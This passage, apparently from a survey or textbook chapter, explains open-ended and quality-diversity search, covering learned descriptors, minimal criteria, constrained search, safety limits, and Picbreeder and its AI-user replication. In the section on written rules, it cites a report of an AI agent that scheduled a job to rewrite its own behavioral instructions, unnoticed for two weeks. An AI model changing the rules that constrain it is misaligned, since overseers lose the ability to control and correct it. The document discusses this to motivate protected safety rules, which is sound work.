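| AURORA with a regularly retrained autoencoder | 63.2% | 18.9% | 46.7% | 22.8% |

Counting everything found during the search, QDHF nearly matched the hand-designed descriptor. But its final archives were much less complete, and in the maze they kept only about half as many positions as the hand-designed descriptor's did. The search had found robots for the missing positions but then lost them, presumably because the learned map put them in the same cells as higher-scoring robots. A studio that receives only the final archive would not know that these robots had been found.

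The test against AURORA also favored QDHF, which received answers based on position, while AURORA was given no information that position was the goal. The experiment shows that simple comparisons can convey an intended kind of variety to a search, but not whether people can supply those comparisons consistently.

Ding and colleagues tested part of that problem by reversing some of the arm task's answers at random. With 5% reversed, the final archive covered 58.7% of the positions, hardly less than before. With 20% reversed, coverage fell to 37.9%, still higher than AURORA's. Real judges may also disagree in ways that aren't random. If half compare levels by layout and half by mood, the resulting map may suit neither group, even if each is perfectly consistent.

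### How many judgments are enough

In the arm task, more judgments led to better searches. Search quality also rose with the projection's accuracy at predicting judgments it had not been trained on. Ding and colleagues therefore suggest treating low accuracy as an early warning. If the projection often mispredicts the judge's answers, the studio should collect more answers before it spends money on a long search.

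Experiments with a similar method make the warning look less reliable. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity from Human Feedback*, present DivHF, which asks a judge to pick both the most similar and the most different pair out of three artifacts. If artifacts 1 and 2 are the most similar pair and 1 and 3 the most different, the model assigns this preference the probability

P = exp(λs₁₂) / [exp(λs₁₂) + exp(λs₁₃)],

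where s is the similarity of two descriptors and λ controls how sharply the model distinguishes between them. With similarities of 0.8 and 0.2 and λ = 5, P is about 0.95. Training minimizes −log P. Unlike QDHF's loss, this one never quite reaches zero, so even a correctly ordered comparison keeps pushing the pairs further apart.

Wang and colleagues trained DivHF on 25,000 sets of three walking or running robots. A program again did the judging, by comparing how long each foot had touched the ground. At ten seconds per answer, a person would need about 69 hours to do the same. The researchers also tried 10,000 and 50,000 sets and found that too few led to poor accuracy. They list the need for so many answers as one of the method's limitations.

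They measured how often each descriptor correctly identified both the most similar and the most different pair. Random guessing would succeed one time in six. DivHF succeeded 31% to 72% of the time, depending on the robot, and was more accurate than their version of QDHF on all four robots. An autoencoder trained without judgments succeeded 17% of the time on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, which is about the same as guessing.

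But the most accurate descriptor produced the highest-scoring search on only two of the four robots. The exceptions were HalfCheetah and Walker2D, which both have two legs. The researchers scored each search by adding up the quality of the best robot found for each pattern of foot contact. On HalfCheetah, the full version of DivHF had the highest accuracy, 56%, and scored about 853,000, while a simpler version with 35% accuracy scored about 1,368,000.

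One possible reason is that the accuracy test checks only whether the descriptor ranks distances correctly. MAP-Elites also depends on the size of the distances, because it divides the space into cells. A descriptor can get most comparisons right and still squeeze half of the interesting robots into a few cells. So besides checking accuracy, the studio should run a short trial search and look at the results.

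The hand-written foot-contact descriptor scored about 2.5 times as high as DivHF on average. It had an unfair advantage because it also defined the score. Even so, a designer who can already write down the right measure has little reason to replace it with one learned from thousands of comparisons.

### A model in place of the judges

QDHF's third task was to produce varied images with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. Nobody had a formula for the right kind of variety, so the researchers used DreamSim, a model trained on people's judgments of about 20,000 sets of three images. DreamSim served as what Hughes and colleagues call a proxy observer, making 10,000 similarity comparisons during the search.

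The researchers then showed people the resulting images next to a set of random Stable Diffusion images that a program had selected for the best match to the prompt. Across 100 simple prompts, people found QDHF's set more diverse in 66.7% of judgments and the other set in 24.8%. They preferred QDHF's set in 58.4% and the other in 31.9%. These answers are better evidence than the paper's automatic diversity score, which also came from DreamSim. But the researchers didn't compare QDHF with a hand-designed or unsupervised descriptor for images, so the results don't show that learning from judgments was the best way to get this variety.

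The search missed differences that DreamSim failed to detect. For the prompt "an image of urban downtown", it produced day and night scenes but little other obvious variety, probably because DreamSim was poor at telling cityscapes apart. A descriptor can also match people's sense of difference and still produce variety they don't want. For a prompt about an astronaut riding a horse on Mars, most people judged QDHF's images more diverse, yet more than half preferred the less diverse set.

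### Choosing between learned descriptors

Etcheverry and colleagues let the user choose among several learned descriptors instead of training one from comparisons. Their system, HOLMES, starts with one autoencoder for all Lenia patterns. When that autoencoder stops improving, HOLMES divides the patterns into two groups and trains a new autoencoder for each. Eleven splits produce 12 final groups, each with its own descriptor. One group might vary in the outline of its creatures and another in the spacing of its stripes.

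After each split, the search pauses so a user can look at a few patterns from each current group and score the groups. The search then explores the high-scoring groups more. The user gives an average of about 6 scores per pause, or about 66 in all, far fewer than the 1,000 answers in QDHF's arm task.

In the experiment, however, the user was a program that scored each group by counting how many creature-like patterns, or in other runs how many spreading textures, a classifier found in it. With this guidance, HOLMES found more variety within the chosen category than without it. A single autoencoder did well on creatures but poorly on textures, and its features had almost stopped changing after 200 patterns. A person did take part in a separate test, which helped the researchers choose the descriptors for measuring the results. Nobody tested whether a person scoring the groups at each pause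 would be as consistent as the program, or would be happy with what the search found.

Having few scores also limits the user, who can favor a group but can't change which differences its autoencoder has learned. If all 12 groups ignore symmetry, no combination of scores will direct the search toward it.

### When a readable axis is worth more

Learned axes often mix several properties. In the maze experiment, both QDHF and AURORA produced a rotated version of the maze, so moving along one axis changed a robot's position in both directions. This hardly matters to the search, but it matters more to someone who wants to ask for robots in the east wing. In QDHF's images of a bear in a national park, one axis ran from large objects to small ones and also from land to water, so a person who used that axis to ask for a small bear might also get one in the water.

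A larger descriptor may fit people's judgments better but be harder to use. Wang and colleagues found that doubling the number of descriptor features raised accuracy, but they warn that a space with too many features can be hard for people to understand and for the algorithm to search. Retraining the encoder can also change what each part of the space represents. If the studio's archive had a gap in one corner on Monday and the encoder was retrained on Tuesday, nobody can tell whether the gap has been filled.

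A readable axis is worth using, even if it captures the variation somewhat less accurately, when people have to act on it, for example to request a missing kind of game level, explain a decision or compare this month's archive with last month's. When they only want an interesting collection to browse, a learned descriptor may serve them better, especially for images and other artifacts whose important differences are hard to name.

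The studio can also use both by searching with learned axes and storing a copy of every good level in a second archive sorted by size and difficulty. Ding and colleagues kept such a second archive to evaluate their searches, and it held many positions that QDHF's own archive had lost. A designer could also interpret QDHF's projection if the studio started from features such as the number of ladders and enemies, because each axis would then be a weighted sum of those features. A designer would learn very little from the weights on the 512 features that a vision model supplied for the images.

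People can monitor a feature, such as violence, without making it an axis. Morel and colleagues let the user state a range for a readable feature, such as the share of an image that is dark, and use that range only to label patterns as inside or outside it. Half of the time the search breeds from patterns inside the range, and otherwise from the whole collection. It measures variety with its own list of general image features. In the experiments, that list of ten included the feature that the range applied to, but the method doesn't require this. A studio that wanted to limit violence without exploring every degree of it would leave violence off the list.

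In a simulated chemical reaction that forms spots and stripes, 13.7% of the patterns from this search fell within the range, compared with 5.6% without the preference and 0.7% for random sampling. In Lenia the figures were 19.5%, 11.0% and 8.3%. Overall variety stayed close to that of the search without the preference. If users change their minds, the program relabels the stored patterns and continues instead of restarting. The researchers set the range in advance, so they did not test how well people steer with it. They also acknowledge that many preferences don't fit a simple range, and suggest that users could mark examples as wanted or unwanted instead. The program would then have to learn the boundary too, and someone would have to check where it lay.

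## Setting limits with minimal criteria and constraints

A behavior descriptor defines which differences a search pursues, but it rules nothing out. The studio may want levels of every size and difficulty but still reject any that no player can finish. How it rejects them affects which other levels the search can find.

### A pass mark instead of a score

Suppose the generator has made a level with 12 routes, which nobody can finish, and a level with 6 routes, which most players can finish. An objective that counts routes ranks the first level higher. If the studio subtracts a penalty of 4 points from unfinishable levels, the first still scores higher, 8 to 6. A penalty of 10 puts the second ahead until the search finds an unfinishable level with 17 routes, which scores 7. A long search may find artifacts whose other merits outweigh the penalty.

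Under a minimal criterion, a level that nobody can finish cannot reproduce, however many routes it has. The criterion doesn't rank the levels that pass, so a level that one player in a hundred can finish qualifies just as one that everybody can finish does. The designer can use the criterion alone or add a second rule for choosing among the passing levels, as MAP-Elites does when it compares the routes of levels in the same cell.

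Lehman and Stanley's *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction* (2010) added such a criterion to novelty search. In minimal criteria novelty search, the algorithm scores a robot's behavior for novelty only if the robot meets a basic requirement, such as staying inside the maze. Plain novelty search rarely solved the maze when it had no outer walls, and the requirement replaces those walls. The paper also presents the criterion as a model of nature, where all successful organisms must survive and reproduce, and evolution keeps finding new ways for them to do so.

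### Four conditions and a world to test them in

Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, went further and proposed that open-ended evolution can't do without a minimal criterion. They listed four conditions that they expect every open-ended system to satisfy:

1. An individual must meet a nontrivial criterion before it can reproduce.
2. New individuals must create new ways of meeting the criterion, as trees did for giraffes.
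3. Individuals must decide for themselves where and how they interact with the world.
4. Nothing in the way the system encodes individuals may cap their size or complexity.

They deliberately left fitness off the list, because ranking individuals against each other may cut off a promising line. A criterion applies to each individual separately. But if none of the first generation meets it, none can reproduce and the run ends. The designer therefore has to find a first individual that passes, and that choice influences where evolution can go.

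Soros and Stanley built a simulated world called Chromaria to test the conditions. Its creatures are small colored images steered by neural networks. Each one crawls out from the center to look for a place to plant itself, and it may reproduce only if its colors roughly match the ground there. The program sorts the pixels of the creature's body, and those of the ground it senses, into eight colors and adds up the differences:

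difference = |b₁ − g₁| + … + |b₈ − g₈|

Here b₁ is the first color's share of the body and g₁ is its share of the ground. A creature that is half magenta and half blue, on ground that is 80% magenta and 20% blue, has a difference of 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. This is below the limit of 1, so the creature can plant. Its body then stays there and becomes ground for later creatures, so a new color opens up a place for others like it. Every creature that plants gets a turn to reproduce, so there is no explicit competition.

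The first experiment tested only the second condition. In ten of twenty runs, the researchers stopped creatures from sensing one another, so planted bodies no longer offered new places to plant. After 50,000 reproductions, creatures had spread into new colors and locations only in the ordinary worlds. Their paths also varied more there than in the altered worlds, with an average variance in position of 1,273 against 380 in one version of the world and 1,579 against 625 in the other.

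### Too strict and too loose

In *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016) tested the criterion by running Chromaria 50 times from the same starting creature, for 350,000 reproductions each. They varied only how closely a creature had to match the ground to reproduce. In ten control runs, every creature reproduced regardless of what it did. They divided the space of possible body colors into 216 bins, then counted the bins that creatures ever occupied and the separate clusters of occupied bins at any one time.

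| Required match | Runs | Color bins ever filled, of 216 | Separate color clusters at one time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (strict) | 10 | 51 | 1.3 |
| 87.5% (moderate) | 20 | 178.5 | 2.2 |
| 75% (forgiving) | 10 | 216 | 8.6 |
| No criterion | 10 | 216 | 12.2 |

Under the strict rule, the world barely changed, and the creatures stayed close to the magenta and blue of their first ancestor. The forgiving rule produced the widest range of behavior. With no criterion, creatures started crashing into walls, and in every control run the population eventually lost the ability to send a planting request, although the program would have granted any request.

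However, the worlds without a criterion look best when judged by color counts. Bodies in these worlds stayed as colorful as ever while behavior deteriorated, so a studio that relied on this single measure of diversity would have picked the worst setting.

The share of candidates that pass can mislead too. Soros and colleagues found that planting success roughly doubled over the runs at every level of strictness. A high pass rate may mean only that the population has settled on the few designs the rule allows. Checking for this requires comparing the candidates that pass now with those that passed earlier.

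The experiment doesn't show where a criterion becomes too loose, because it tested no settings between a 75% match and no criterion at all. The 75% rule may also have been looser than it sounds. In the 2014 formula, an 87.5% match allows a difference of at most 1 out of 8, so a 75% match would allow 2, the largest difference two sets of color shares can have. If the later version kept the same arithmetic, almost any creature that shared a color with the ground could plant. It still had to move away from its birthplace and then try to plant, and apparently that was enough to prevent the collapse. For the studio, this suggests starting with a loose rule about something a level must *do* and tightening it only when junk gets through. Chromaria is one small world, though, and its percentages don't apply to game levels.

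### Criteria that move with the population

A search can run out of new ways to satisfy a fixed rule. *Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (Brant and Stanley, 2017) instead evolves mazes alongside neural networks that try to solve them, so that each population sets the test for the other. According to *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019), which builds on this work, each network must solve at least one maze, and each maze must be solved by at least one network. Changes in either population give the other new ways to meet its criterion.

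A single run produced a broad range of increasingly complex mazes, along with networks that could solve them. It used no archive or behavior descriptor, so nobody had to decide in advance which differences count as variety. This saves the designer the trouble described in the last section, but it also removes a means of control, because there is no grid in which a person could spot a missing kind of maze and ask for it.

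The rule for mazes also limits how hard a maze can be, but not how easy. It excludes mazes that no network can solve, but always accepts a straight corridor. POET, which evolves obstacle courses together with simulated walkers, sets both limits by admitting a new course only if the current walkers find it neither too hard nor too easy. The studio could do something similar by accepting levels that its automated players finish in, say, 20% to 80% of attempts. As the players improve, easy levels drop out of this range and harder ones enter it.

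The band depends on who takes the test. If the automated players keep improving, every level in the band could become impossible for a person to finish, and the search would still meet its criterion. A studio that makes games for people should measure at least the upper limit with human players.

### Discarding failures or breeding them

The methods described so far discard anything that fails the criterion, which is wasteful when the failure is small. A game level with one misplaced door may be impossible to finish but otherwise excellent.

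Feasible-infeasible two-population search keeps forbidden levels in a separate population. It selects permitted levels for quality, as usual, and forbidden ones for how close they come to being permitted, for instance by how few rules they break. An altered copy of any level goes into the permitted population if it passes and into the forbidden population if it fails. Constrained novelty search uses the same division but rewards permitted levels for novelty. Constrained MAP-Elites keeps both populations inside each cell of the grid, and Interactive Constrained MAP-Elites adds a human designer.

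A small map shows what the second population can do. Each square stands for a kind of level, and each alteration moves a level one square up, down, left or right with equal probability.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | | forbidden | | |
| 2 | | | forbidden | | best levels |
| 3 | | | forbidden | | |

A search that discards forbidden levels fills the six squares in columns A and B and then stops making progress. It never reaches columns D and E, even though everything in them is permitted.

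The search with two populations keeps a level that lands on C1, a forbidden square. An altered copy of that level moves to B1, C2 or D1, so one copy in three reaches D1, where it is permitted again. Its descendants can then reach the best levels, on E2. The shortest route from the start to E2 takes five alterations and passes through only one forbidden square.

This works well because the forbidden strip is narrow. If it were three columns wide, a level in the middle would be two steps from the permitted region and a level at either edge only one. Selection in the second population favors levels that are nearly permitted, so it would favor the edges and work against crossing the strip. The studio could instead allow larger changes. A change that moves a level two squares at once can jump a single column without a forbidden level being stored, although most large changes to a working level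 will probably break it.

The studio has good reason to keep a second population if it forbids the levels in column C only because they are broken. If it forbids them because they are cruel or illegal, the second population accumulates levels the studio never wanted to make, and selection pushes those levels toward the edge of what the studio's rules allow.

### Harm done by the test itself

Discarding forbidden levels also doesn't stop the search from producing them. It only stops them from having descendants. Once the six squares in A and B are full and the program picks parents at random, about 15% of the altered copies land in column C, which is forbidden. The program measures and discards these copies without using them to change how it makes new ones, so it keeps making forbidden levels. With game levels, this wastes computer time, but a real robot may be broken by the time the program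 rejects its controller.

A program can check some properties of an artifact without running it. If a rule forbids more than ten enemies, the program can count them in the level file. Other properties appear only in use, so designers usually test for them in simulation. Ecoffet and colleagues expect many near-term risks of open-ended search to come from this step, because an agent that behaves well in simulation may fail in the real world. They suggest testing the transfer first with two simulations, a crude one for the search and a more accurate one in place of reality. With POET, someone could change a few physical constants of the obstacle course and see which walkers fall over. This test takes little effort, but it can only reveal failures that the second simulation's makers thought to model.

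Ecoffet and colleagues' benchmark for staying out of forbidden cells altogether, selective discovery, uses an existing version of MAP-Elites in which each cell of the archive stands for a category of image, and an image-recognition network scores how well each picture fits. The search receives a list of categories to fill and a list to avoid, and the designer steers it mainly by choosing which cells supply parents. Ecoffet and colleagues hope that a search could use how categories are related in meaning, for example by no longer breeding from pistols and holsters in order to avoid rifles.

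That may not work well. Mouret and Clune found ancestors in distant parts of their archive, and a picture of a flute could easily be a better starting point for a rifle than a picture of a holster. The benchmark would safely measure how often this happens, since a picture of a rifle harms nobody. In a simpler version, novelty search must find as many new robot behaviors as possible without ever testing one that hits a wall. The paper proposes both tasks but runs neither. It also raises the question of how much the search must give up to reach a given level of confidence in safety. For a real robot, this is probably the more useful question, because guaranteeing no crashes at all may prevent the robot from moving.

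### Limits on distance and pace

Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping exploration close to behavior that people already know to be safe. If S is the set of safe examples and d measures the difference between two artifacts, the search may try x only when

the smallest d(x, s), over all s in S, is at most ε.

On the map, let S be the squares in A and B and let ε be one step. The rule keeps the search out of D and E, which are harmless, but allows it to test all of column C, which is next to B. The limit protects people only if nearby artifacts are about as safe as the known ones. That assumption often fails in chemistry, where a small change to a molecule can make it toxic. Sheth and colleagues recognize part of the problem and call for measures of novelty that also account for how close an artifact is to a safety limit.

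Whether S can grow also matters. A fixed S permanently limits where the search can go. If every artifact that passes the test is added to S, the search can move any distance in small steps, and after a thousand steps the original safe examples give little assurance that new artifacts are safe.

One technique on their list, Gaussian-process confidence bounds, replaces the fixed distance with an estimate of risk. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts a result from earlier trials and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. Suppose a walking robot can survive an impact of 5. For a familiar gait, the model predicts an impact of 2 with a margin of 1. The cautious estimate, which adds twice the margin to the prediction, is 4, so the search may try the gait. For a strange new gait, the model also predicts 2, but with a margin of 3. The cautious estimate is now 8, so the search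 rules the gait out. The new gait may be safe, but it is excluded because it is unfamiliar, which is the reason novelty search would have picked it. The search can still make progress by trying gaits slightly different from those already tested, since each trial reduces the uncertainty about similar gaits.

Sheth and colleagues also propose budgets for complexity or novelty, which limit how much may change from one artifact to the next. The studio might allow each level one type of object that its parent didn't have. Such a budget gives people time to learn each addition. It also fits Soros and Stanley's fourth condition, that complexity must have room to grow, better than a fixed maximum size would. If they are right, a fixed maximum would eventually end the open-ended search, while a budget would only slow it.

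But the changes add up, so after 40 generations a level could contain 40 new types of object, each of which somebody approved, in a combination that nobody has thought about. The studio would need to review whole levels now and then as well as the latest change. The unit used for the budget also matters, because a limit on lines of code favors programs that cram more into each line.

Sheth and colleagues argue that safety, speed and novelty form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two necessarily worsens the third. Their argument is mostly intuitive. In Chromaria, a loose criterion led to more interesting behavior than no criterion at all, which counts against reading the triangle to mean that every limit reduces novelty. That criterion tested competence, though, and a rule against harm may well reduce novelty more. The practical advice from Sheth and colleagues is easier to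 accept. They recommend that designers explore freely in art and games, explore more slowly in drug discovery, and write down which trade-off they chose.

### Rules written before the search begins

Sheth and colleagues' last kind of limit is a set of written principles that a language model applies to each artifact. Principles can cover more cases than a list of forbidden tiles. "Do not humiliate the player" applies even to levels nobody has imagined, although the model's interpretation needs checking, like any other judge's. They present principles as a way to prevent some classes of failure and concede that principles won't capture every unsafe behavior.

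The search must also be unable to change the rules that limit it. The paper cites a report about OpenClaw, an AI agent that scheduled a nightly job to add new behavioral instructions to its own configuration file. No one noticed the change in its behavior for two weeks. The agent was in ordinary use, not part of an experiment, but a self-modifying search could similarly alter any principle stored in a file it can edit.

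Even a protected rule reflects what its writers could foresee. Suppose the studio forbids pits without an exit because they trap the player. The search then produces a ring of moving platforms that carries the player around indefinitely. The level contains no pit, so it passes. The selective discovery benchmark has the same limitation, since both of its lists exist before the search starts.

The studio could instead accept only levels made of approved parts. This would stop the ring of platforms, but it would also have stopped the first moving platform. As a compromise, the studio could automatically accept levels that fit an existing category and have a person review any others before players try them. It would then need a reliable way to recognize new kinds of level and enough people to review them.

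## Letting people do the selecting: Picbreeder and its replication

On Picbreeder, a website that opened in August 2007, visitors looked at small pictures and chose which ones should have offspring. Their choices alone directed the search. The site used no quality score, behavior descriptor or list of forbidden results.

### Pictures drawn by small networks

People can only choose among the pictures a program shows them, and nearly every random arrangement of pixels looks like static. Picbreeder therefore bred compositional pattern-producing networks (CPPNs), small neural networks that each generate one picture. A CPPN takes a pixel's x and y coordinates and its distance from the center, and returns that pixel's hue, saturation and brightness (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011, *Picbreeder*). Running the network once for every pixel produces the whole picture.

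Each node in the network multiplies its inputs by connection weights, adds them up and applies a simple function, such as a sine wave or a Gaussian (a bell curve). Suppose a tiny network computes

brightness = Gaussian(x) + w · sin(10y),

where x = 0 is the middle of the picture. The Gaussian has the same value at x and −x, so the left half mirrors the right. The sine wave rises and falls as y changes, which adds horizontal stripes, and a larger weight w makes the stripes stronger on both halves at once. Faces, insects and buildings have this kind of symmetry and repetition. But random CPPNs mostly draw patterns that look like nothing in particular, so it took people's selections to find the faces and insects.

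An algorithm called NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies) generated the variation. It starts with very small networks, randomly changes their weights, and occasionally adds a node or a connection. A new node whose only input is Gaussian(x) also has symmetric output, so later additions can build on an existing regularity. By 2010, the average published picture came from a network with about 50 nodes and 147 connections.

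### Branching from other people's pictures

A Picbreeder user saw 15 pictures, selected between one and 14 of them as parents, and pressed a button to get 15 offspring. A slider made the random changes larger or smaller. When users liked a picture enough, they published it. Anyone else could then branch from it by loading a copy of its network and breeding from there. The original stayed on the site, so two people who wanted different things from a picture could each breed it in a different direction.

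An earlier website, the Living Image Project, asked its users to vote on one shared population instead. Each generation needed 300 votes, and after 14 months and 8,346 votes the project had completed 25 generations. Votes from users who wanted different things could also cancel each other out.

By August 2010, Picbreeder had received over 85,000 visits and had more than 500 registered users. These users and anonymous visitors had published over 7,500 pictures, including 827 by the researchers, and 88.1% of the pictures branched from earlier ones. On average, the user who published a picture had bred it for about 20 generations (the median was 11), but its full ancestry ran to about 151 generations, spread over nearly ten earlier sessions. Single users of such programs usually tire after 10 to 20 generations, and fewer than 2% of Picbreeder's 763 top-rated pictures had an ancestry that short.

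The ratings also provide evidence about stepping stones. A top-rated picture had 0.37 top-rated children on average, compared with 0.09 for pictures in general, so popular pictures were good places to start. Yet most top-rated pictures had parents outside the top-rated group, and the site would have lost those parents if it had kept only top-rated pictures. This evidence is broader than the four ancestries that Mouret and Clune traced. However, a picture needed at least three ratings to enter the top-rated group, and the average picture had received only 1.37, so some of those parents may have been liked by the few people who rated them but had too few ratings to qualify.

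The ten users who published the most, about 2% of those registered, produced more than half of the top-rated pictures. One person published over 2,500 pictures, roughly a third of the collection. Most visitors bred none, so the collection reflects the interests of a few enthusiasts more than those of the public. The ratings on the front page may also have influenced what everyone else chose.

The site kept growing for several more years. In *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley counted almost 10,000 pictures and over 1,000 users after seven years. The site closed around 2016, but a record of 9,758 published pictures and their ancestry survives.

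### Why pictures are an easy case

Picbreeder shows that untrained people can lead a search to recognizable and surprising things without a written goal. But its users had an unusually easy job because they could judge a picture at a glance. An ancestry of 151 generations with 15 pictures each contains about 2,265 pictures. At one second per picture, looking at them all takes 38 minutes. If the candidates were game levels that each took five minutes to play, the same ancestry would take 189 hours.

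The pictures were also harmless. A bad choice wasted a few seconds of a user's time, and nobody had to reject an attractive picture because of what it might do later. A drug company or the overseer of a coding agent therefore can't learn from Picbreeder whether people would notice a hidden fault in something they liked.

Finally, the users were volunteers who bred what they enjoyed and left when they got bored, so their selections record immediate liking. Endorsement is approval that people keep after they understand an artifact, and it is hard to tell apart from liking when the artifact is a picture of a butterfly. The studio could use a Picbreeder-style screen for the look of its levels, where liking is most of what matters, but it would need a different procedure to find out whether a level is cruel.

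### Vision-language models as users

Nobody can rerun Picbreeder's history with different users to see what would have changed. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, built a version that they could rerun by replacing the people with vision-language models, which accept both images and text. Their default was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A session went like this:

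1. The model looked at 100 published pictures, 20 each from the top-rated, best new, most branched, latest and randomly drawn ones. It picked one to branch from or started with random networks.
2. The program showed it 15 pictures, and the model picked one or more as parents. It could also change the color settings or the size of the mutations.
3. After 20 generations, the model published one picture and gave it a title.

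Fresh copies of the model rated published pictures from 1 to 5. Each experiment ran for 2,000 sessions, with one picture per session, and the researchers repeated it with six random seeds. At first they let the models decide when to publish, but the models quickly published one minor variation after another, so the researchers fixed the session length. The fixed length is close to the human average of 22 generations, but it removes much of the variation seen in human sessions. Half of those lasted 11 generations or fewer, and the longest lasted 765.

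The paper describes its agents as having no explicit objectives, but their instructions include the goal of evolving "images that resemble familiar real-world objects". Picbreeder gave its users no such goal and encouraged them to follow whatever interested them. Some of the difference in results between the people and the models may therefore come from the instructions.

### Four ways to score an archive

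*Semantic recall* measures how well an archive depicts a list of 1,824 ordinary things. The SigLIP 2 model places pictures and words in the same space, so a picture of a dog lands near the word "dog". The score depends on how close each word is to the nearest picture in the archive, so a picture of something that isn't on the list adds little to the score, however original it is. The paper describes the score as a sum of distances but treats higher figures as better, so the published figures are apparently average similarities.

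*Visual coverage* measures how widely the pictures spread out. The program picks 100 representatives, starting with a random picture and then repeatedly adding the one farthest from all those it has already picked. It then finds the smallest radius r at which circles around the representatives contain the whole archive:

r = the largest distance from any picture to its nearest representative

Suppose the pictures lie on a line at positions 0, 1, 2 and 10, and the program picks only two representatives, first 0 and then 10. Then r is 2, the distance from the picture at 2 to the representative at 0. Adding fifty copies of the picture at 1 would not change r, but adding a single picture at 6 would double it to 4, whether that picture showed a new animal or meaningless noise.

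*Semantic coverage* applies the same calculation to one-sentence captions that Gemini 2.5 Pro writes for the pictures. *Tree balance* measures how evenly the family tree divides into branches.

| Who chose | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Model, default settings | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
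| Model, 25% random choices | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| Model, memory of the full session | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 | 0.350 |
| Model, 1,000 personas | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
| Nobody (all choices random) | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |

The default model comes close to people in semantic recall, the score most like the goal in its instructions, but its visual coverage is no better than with random choice. The random archive has the best tree balance because random branching spreads descendants evenly, so a higher balance score doesn't mean a better archive.

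### Noise, memory and personas

With default settings, the model filled its archives with dozens of nearly identical foxes and fishbones. To reduce this repetition, Earle and colleagues replaced some of the model's selections with random ones. When 25% of selections were random, variety increased and recall stayed about the same, but the pictures were less sharp. Higher percentages reduced recall. Some recognizable forms appeared even when every selection within the sessions was random and the model could only rate pictures and choose where to branch. Random selection did little for tree balance because the model kept branching from the same pictures.

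More memory helped the model only up to a point. When it could see only the current page, it often published duplicates. Letting it see one previous step, the default, helped a lot. Letting it see ten made things worse, and several of the resulting archives contained huge numbers of almost photorealistic soda-can lids. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues' project page, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), includes a replay of one of these runs in which all the pictures on the top-rated list are can lids, each with a perfect 5. The copies of the model that rated the pictures had the same preferences as the copies that bred them, so the ratings couldn't correct those preferences.

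Variety recovered with memory of the full session, but the researchers had also added an instruction to explain how each published picture differed from existing ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of memory from the effect of the instruction. The paper calls the full session the most varied memory setting, although it reports higher visual coverage for one step of memory (0.614 versus 0.595).

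A language model wrote up to 1,000 short personality traits to serve as personas, and each session began with one of them. With only ten traits, agents with different traits kept to separate parts of the archive. One trait described a search for the red of terracotta clay, and the agent with that trait published near-identical red swatches and could always find one of its own among the 100 pictures on offer. With 1,000 traits, an agent rarely saw its own kind of picture and probably had to start from another agent's. Earle and colleagues hope that this mismatch could eventually produce something like the bold leaps of human users.

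They illustrate those leaps with the ancestries of two cars, one selected by humans and one by a model. The human one passes through a face, an eye and a frog. The model's begins with an abstract bird and continues through a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament, so it reached car parts by the second step. The comparison covers only this one pair of cars.

### Where the scores and the researchers' eyes disagree

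The archives with 1,000 personas match the human archive within the margin of error on recall and semantic coverage, and are slightly behind it on visual coverage. But when the researchers looked at the pictures, they found the human archive more varied, refined and evocative. Between 10% and 20% of the pictures in the many-persona archives were busy, mostly gray patterns in which the researchers could recognize nothing. The other experiments produced almost no such patterns.

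Earle and colleagues suspect that these patterns work like adversarial images, which a neural network confidently labels as some object although people see only texture. An agent with the trait of looking for the visual equivalent of a wailing siren may find one in a field of zigzags. Other traits were more or less direct preferences for noise, such as a fondness for bad television reception.

Semantic coverage is a poor check for this problem, because the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the pictures and wrote the captions. If it describes noisy pictures as many different things, the score will rise. Visual coverage comes from another model, but any picture unlike the rest can raise it, as the example with the line shows. The researchers don't report what the scores would be without the noisy pictures. They propose captioning the same picture several times to see whether the descriptions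 agree, and suggest studies with human judges, which they haven't yet run.

Their preference for the human archive also has weaknesses, because they knew which archive was which and some of the pictures in their figures are hand-picked. A simple improvement would be to mix pictures from both archives, hide where they came from and ask people to describe what they see. The studio should do the same with its levels if it lets models with different personas choose them. Otherwise it might pay for 1,000 levels that its models describe differently but its players can't tell apart.

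A stronger model wouldn't necessarily help. Gemini 3 Pro did worse than the older 2.5 Pro and kept returning to mushrooms, while smaller models drifted toward noise. Cost also limits how many alternatives researchers can try, because a run with full session memory and about as many pictures as the human archive costs around $10,000.

### Two skulls that look the same

A CPPN's picture shows its output for every possible input, so a Picbreeder user can see everything a network does. But the picture still leaves out something important, as Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) show in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They took the network behind a well-known Picbreeder skull, rearranged it into regular layers without changing what it computes, and made a second network with the same layout but random weights. They then trained the second network to reproduce the skull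 by gradient descent, the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The two networks' pictures look identical.

Because every node in a CPPN also produces an image, Kumar and colleagues could compare the networks node by node. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists, and separate nodes correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. They call this a unified factored representation, in which the network encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features apart. The trained network is a patchwork whose two halves match only in the final layer. They call this a fractured entangled representation, in which separate parts of the network do the same job while unrelated features interfere with each other.

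The difference matters when someone wants to change the skull. In the Picbreeder network, changing a single weight can open the mouth or make one eye wink, and the result still looks like a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues chose examples that were typical of each network but showed it at its best, and they published all the others. They found the same pattern in two more Picbreeder images.

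The first kind of network is a better starting point for a person steering a search. If a level generator had one weight that controlled the width of pits, a designer could adjust it and know what to expect. The studio could find out which kind of network a generator has by changing its settings one at a time, since the finished levels wouldn't show the difference.

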